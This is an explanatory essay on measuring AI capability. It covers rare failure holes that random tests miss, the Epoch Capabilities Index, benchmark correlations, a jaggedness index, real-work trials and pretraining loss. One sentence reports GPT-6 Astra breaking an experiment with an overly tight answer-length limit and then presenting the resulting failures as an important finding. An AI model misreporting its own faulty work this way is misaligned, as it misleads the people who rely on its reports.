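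The comparison with KataGo isn't entirely fair to the program either. Nobody can look for a Go champion's weaknesses by playing millions of games against a frozen copy of the champion, and such a search might well find one. A champion who lost to a strange trick would also be ready for it in the next game, while KataGo can't learn from a loss until its developers train it again.

AI therefore looks uneven partly because people judge it against the human pattern of abilities. A person who can write a novel but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers would look very uneven if judged against a calculator's abilities.

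This is a good reply to anyone who treats a silly mistake as proof that a model has no intelligence, but it is less helpful to someone deciding how far to trust a model. People have had a long time to learn where human judgement fails, and they use rulers, calculators and second opinions to compensate. They know much less about where a model will fail, and they can't predict it from the mistakes humans make. Bhatia's model solved the hard puzzles and failed the easy ones, the opposite of what a teacher would expect from a pupil. Copies of a model also have the same holes, so asking a second copy may not provide a useful second opinion.

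### Why random tests miss holes

A random test of 100 tasks can easily miss a hole that covers 1 per cent of all possible tasks. If a model fails on one task in 200, it will get a perfect score on 61 per cent of such tests (0.995^100). Even a test with 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would miss the problem 8 per cent of the time. An examiner would need about 600 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Bhatia's 3,000 random puzzle tests had about one chance in a thousand of including an arrangement within 20 moves of the solution, and he would have needed about nine million for a 95 per cent chance.

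A perfect score on 100 tasks rules out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A model that fails on one request in 200 and handles ten million requests a day would fail 50,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that tasks arrive at random. An opponent who knows about a hole can aim for it every time. If a Go program lost one ordinary game in 200 because it misplayed a certain position, it would win 99.5 per cent of its ordinary games, but it might win almost none against an opponent who could always bring about that position.

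Finding rare holes therefore takes a deliberate search, like the one Wang and colleagues made with their adversary. A search can show that a hole exists, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it, because the searcher keeps only the failures. Researchers still need a large random sample of the tasks people give these systems to estimate that frequency.

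## Overall capability scores and ability profiles

A model can have surprising holes in its abilities and still beat another model on almost every benchmark. Epoch AI ranked language models on more than a dozen benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

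Psychologists use factor analysis to find the general factor in people's test scores, and it gives similar results for AI. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports a share of 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks and cites an earlier figure of 66 per cent for 591 models.

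These correlations are the best argument for summing up a model in one number. If they hold, someone who knows only a model's maths score can make a fair guess at how well it writes code. A single number also lets researchers compare models from different years, which few individual benchmarks allow because they saturate quickly.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because companies test their models on different benchmarks and a score of 50 per cent means much more on a hard one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Their formula is

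score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and gives 50 per cent when C equals D. The slope α is large if a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of the benchmark to passing most of it.

Here is an invented example with three models and a slope of 1 for both benchmarks.

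| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

Model A's capability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark. Model B is 2 units above that, since σ(2) = 0.88. B scored 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark is also 2 units harder than the easy one. Model C is 1 unit above B, since σ(1) = 0.73. C is therefore 3 units more capable than A, although they have no test in common, and the formula predicts that C would score 95 per cent on the easy benchmark.

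Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. The index excludes models with fewer than four benchmark results.

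In Epoch AI's data, a gap of a point or two between overall scores is poor evidence that one model is better, because the scores are imprecise estimates. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, with an interval from 158.7 to 164.4.

One number summarises the benchmark results well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation. The formula had been fitted to those same scores, so a fairer test is whether the index predicts something else. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted the relationship on about 60 per cent of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm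 of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

### Why the scores correlate

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because both increase with age. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, but most studies of AI benchmarks include models released over several years.

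Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the general level of AI at its release plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the general level varies among the models with a standard deviation of 15 points, the benchmarks correlate at 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.90. Among models released within a few months of each other, the general level might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the correlation drops to 4 / (4 + 25) = 0.14. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations it reports, and the same warning applies to the time-horizon result. The index is probably much better for measuring AI progress since 2023 than for choosing between two models from the same month.

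Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns beyond the general trend using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were better than expected at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse than expected at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

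Many models in Epoch's analysis had not taken every benchmark, so Epoch filled in the missing scores from the five most similar models. This may have made the results look more orderly than they were. Other studies disagree about the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few abilities.

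Even a very strong first component could have two different causes, which the Epoch post calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability helps with all tasks, and anything that improves it raises every score. In the contingent case, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. For example, two companies might train models on ten unrelated skills. If one spends twice as much on each skill as the other, and its model gets a higher score on all ten tests, the scores correlate perfectly even though training in one skill never helps with another.

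The specialised Claude models are some evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make them exceptional at advanced maths. Later scores for separate fields fit the same pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. The differences are small, and both models are extremely good at maths and software engineering, as one would expect if a general ability also mattered. The correlation probably reflects both general ability and shared training targets, but nobody has measured how much is due to each.

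The answer matters most to people with unusual tasks. If the correlation comes mainly from general ability, a high index is a good sign for tasks no developer has thought about, but if it comes mainly from shared targets, the index is a guide only to the kinds of work developers have trained for. Epoch suggests testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, but notes that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

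### What combining benchmarks can't correct

An index also depends on the quality of its benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences for construct validity. Roughly half were meant to measure an abstract quality such as reasoning or harmlessness but didn't define it clearly. Without a clear definition of reasoning, nobody can judge whether a benchmark's questions are a fair sample of it. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests when comparing models.

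Averaging many benchmarks reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If each of 41 benchmarks has an independent error of 10 points, their average has an error of 10/√41, or about 1.6 points. But if a developer's training inflates all 41 scores by 5 points, the average is also inflated by 5. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index can overestimate some models because they were optimized for benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, so these models may be further behind the leaders than their index scores indicate. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and uses independent leaderboards, which helps limit selective reporting but doesn't correct for training aimed at the benchmarks.

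### Profiles of separate abilities

The alternative is to report several abilities side by side, as *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) does. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten abilities worth 10 points each. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from factor analyses of human test scores. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

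GPT-5's total combines very uneven scores. It got full marks (10) for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for working memory, vision and retrieving stored knowledge, 3 for speed, and zero for storing new long-term memories. A system that scored 5.7 in every ability would have the same total but would be useful for quite different things. Strengths make up for weaknesses in the total, whereas a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) would give GPT-5 zero. Neither measure is right for every purpose, because a translation system can do without long-term memory but an assistant that is supposed to learn a job over several months needs it.

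These scores are now more than a year old, and newer models would do better. The choice of abilities is also debatable, because a theory of how people differ may leave out skills that matter in a machine. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem and suggests building profiles from practical skills or from the tasks people use AI for. Practical skills are easier for a buyer to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000 of them.

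### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, also propose a measure of how uneven a profile is. For each task they calculate how far the model is from the human average, in human standard deviations:

z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation.

They then clip z, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Otherwise one task at which computers are vastly better than people could dominate the result. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values:

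J = √[(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²],

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the mean of the z values. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of zero, however good or bad it is.

The paper's example uses the AIME, a 15-question American maths exam, and ARC-AGI-1. People average 6.24 correct answers on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, people average 64.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41 per cent, a z-score of −1.02.

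| Model | Maths | Visual reasoning | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the difference between the two scores. It is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks but improved more at the weaker one, so its J is lower.

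Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, and the figures would be weak evidence that Gemini had become smoother in general. A third task could reverse that impression. If Gemini 3 Pro had a z of −3 on some everyday task, its index would rise from 0.91 to 2.19. The human comparison groups also differ, since AIME entrants are strong young mathematicians, while the ARC scores came from ordinary adults. If the maths comparison also used ordinary adults, both models might reach the limit of 3, and the indexes would then be 2.01 and 1.27.

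The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. A perfect AIME score gives a z of 2.50, while a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives only 1.57, so a model that made no mistakes on either test would have a jaggedness of 0.47.

Developers could also lower the index just by training on tasks like the weakest one in the profile, and there were signs that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material in training. This wouldn't necessarily make the model's abilities more even overall, since untested skills might not improve.

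More importantly, the index can't reveal holes within or between tasks. As with any average score, z is the same whether a model's failures on ARC-AGI-1 are scattered or all on one kind of puzzle. And if none of the tasks test a skill, such as noticing that a car must be at the car wash, failing at it doesn't affect J. A profile with many narrow tasks would reveal more, but each task would need its own human comparison, and gaps would remain between them. The index is best for tracking broad differences between fields. Morris and colleagues suggest, for instance, checking whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes models more jagged.

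### Testing the scores against real work

An index or profile is of little use if it doesn't predict how well a model does work that people need done. Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round. A model's score was the share of the criteria for human employees that its work met, and 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

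*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent, but neither produced work that was ready to use on any task. Similarly, maintainers rejected many SWE-bench repairs that had passed the tests. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

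Epoch followed this in November with *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which again tested six models, this time newer ones, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch graded the work by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they were roughly tied on the index.

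The gap is a good reason not to treat models with the same index as interchangeable, but it is imprecise. If the difference between two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, an 11-task trial like October's would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from a few points to more than 30. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, and Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Dropping solved tasks keeps the trial useful but lowers the average score.

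*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the models differently from the Epoch trial. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. So the Epoch trial doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

Both trials are compatible with a general factor. Even among people, a score from a good IQ test leaves more than half of the variation on a new task unexplained, and a tie on the index predicts only that performance will be similar on average. The index did separate these two models from much weaker ones, but an employer choosing between the two would learn more from a trial on its own tasks.

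The November trial also suggests that benchmarks may miss such differences because questions with one correct answer hardly test whether a model can recognize that its first idea is mediocre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work.

### Predicting unseen text

Some researchers prefer a measure that doesn't involve tasks. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining, and developers can measure how well they do this on text the models have never seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using this measure to compare developers' models and to inform shared safety standards. The post includes OpenAI's own results.

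The calculation is nearly the same as the one Zhang and colleagues used to look for leaked GSM8K questions, but here the text must be absent from the training data. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A lower loss is better. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77.

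A model gets its lowest average loss by predicting the true probabilities of the next token, whereas ordinary benchmark scoring rewards confident guesses. Suppose the next token has a 70 per cent chance of being "return" and a 30 per cent chance of being one alternative. A model that predicts those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. If it instead gives "return" 99 per cent and the alternative 1 per cent, its average loss rises to 1.39, because the loss is very high whenever the alternative appears. Measuring loss also involves no answer options to exploit and no judge who might favour a long or cheerful reply.

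OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own private codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The same post reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token.

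Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 published models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. These rates correspond to relative increases of about 2 per cent and 17 per cent a year in the typical probability of the correct token.

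The acceleration is probably real, but its size is less certain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress before 2025 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. The token change would not explain the steep fall among later models that split text in the same way. OpenAI also admits that the test text is small.

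Loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, so it does not reflect most of the progress made in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed over that period. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126 to 153, largely because developers taught models to reason at length.

It is also hard to translate a loss into abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's figures come only from code, so they may not reflect how well a model predicts medical notes or conversation.

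Like other averages, the loss hides holes. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake at one token in 10,000, giving the correct token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5. The average loss rises by only ln(500)/10,000, or about 0.0006, which improvement at the recent rate would offset in less than two days.

Pretraining loss has been fairly safe from Goodhart's law while developers have used it mainly for their own research. If it became a public ranking, a company could improve its result by training on more code in the style of the test text. A safety limit on loss would instead give companies a reason to avoid lowering it too far. They could stay within the limit by putting more effort into later training, which makes a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Regulators would therefore also need to test what the finished models can do.
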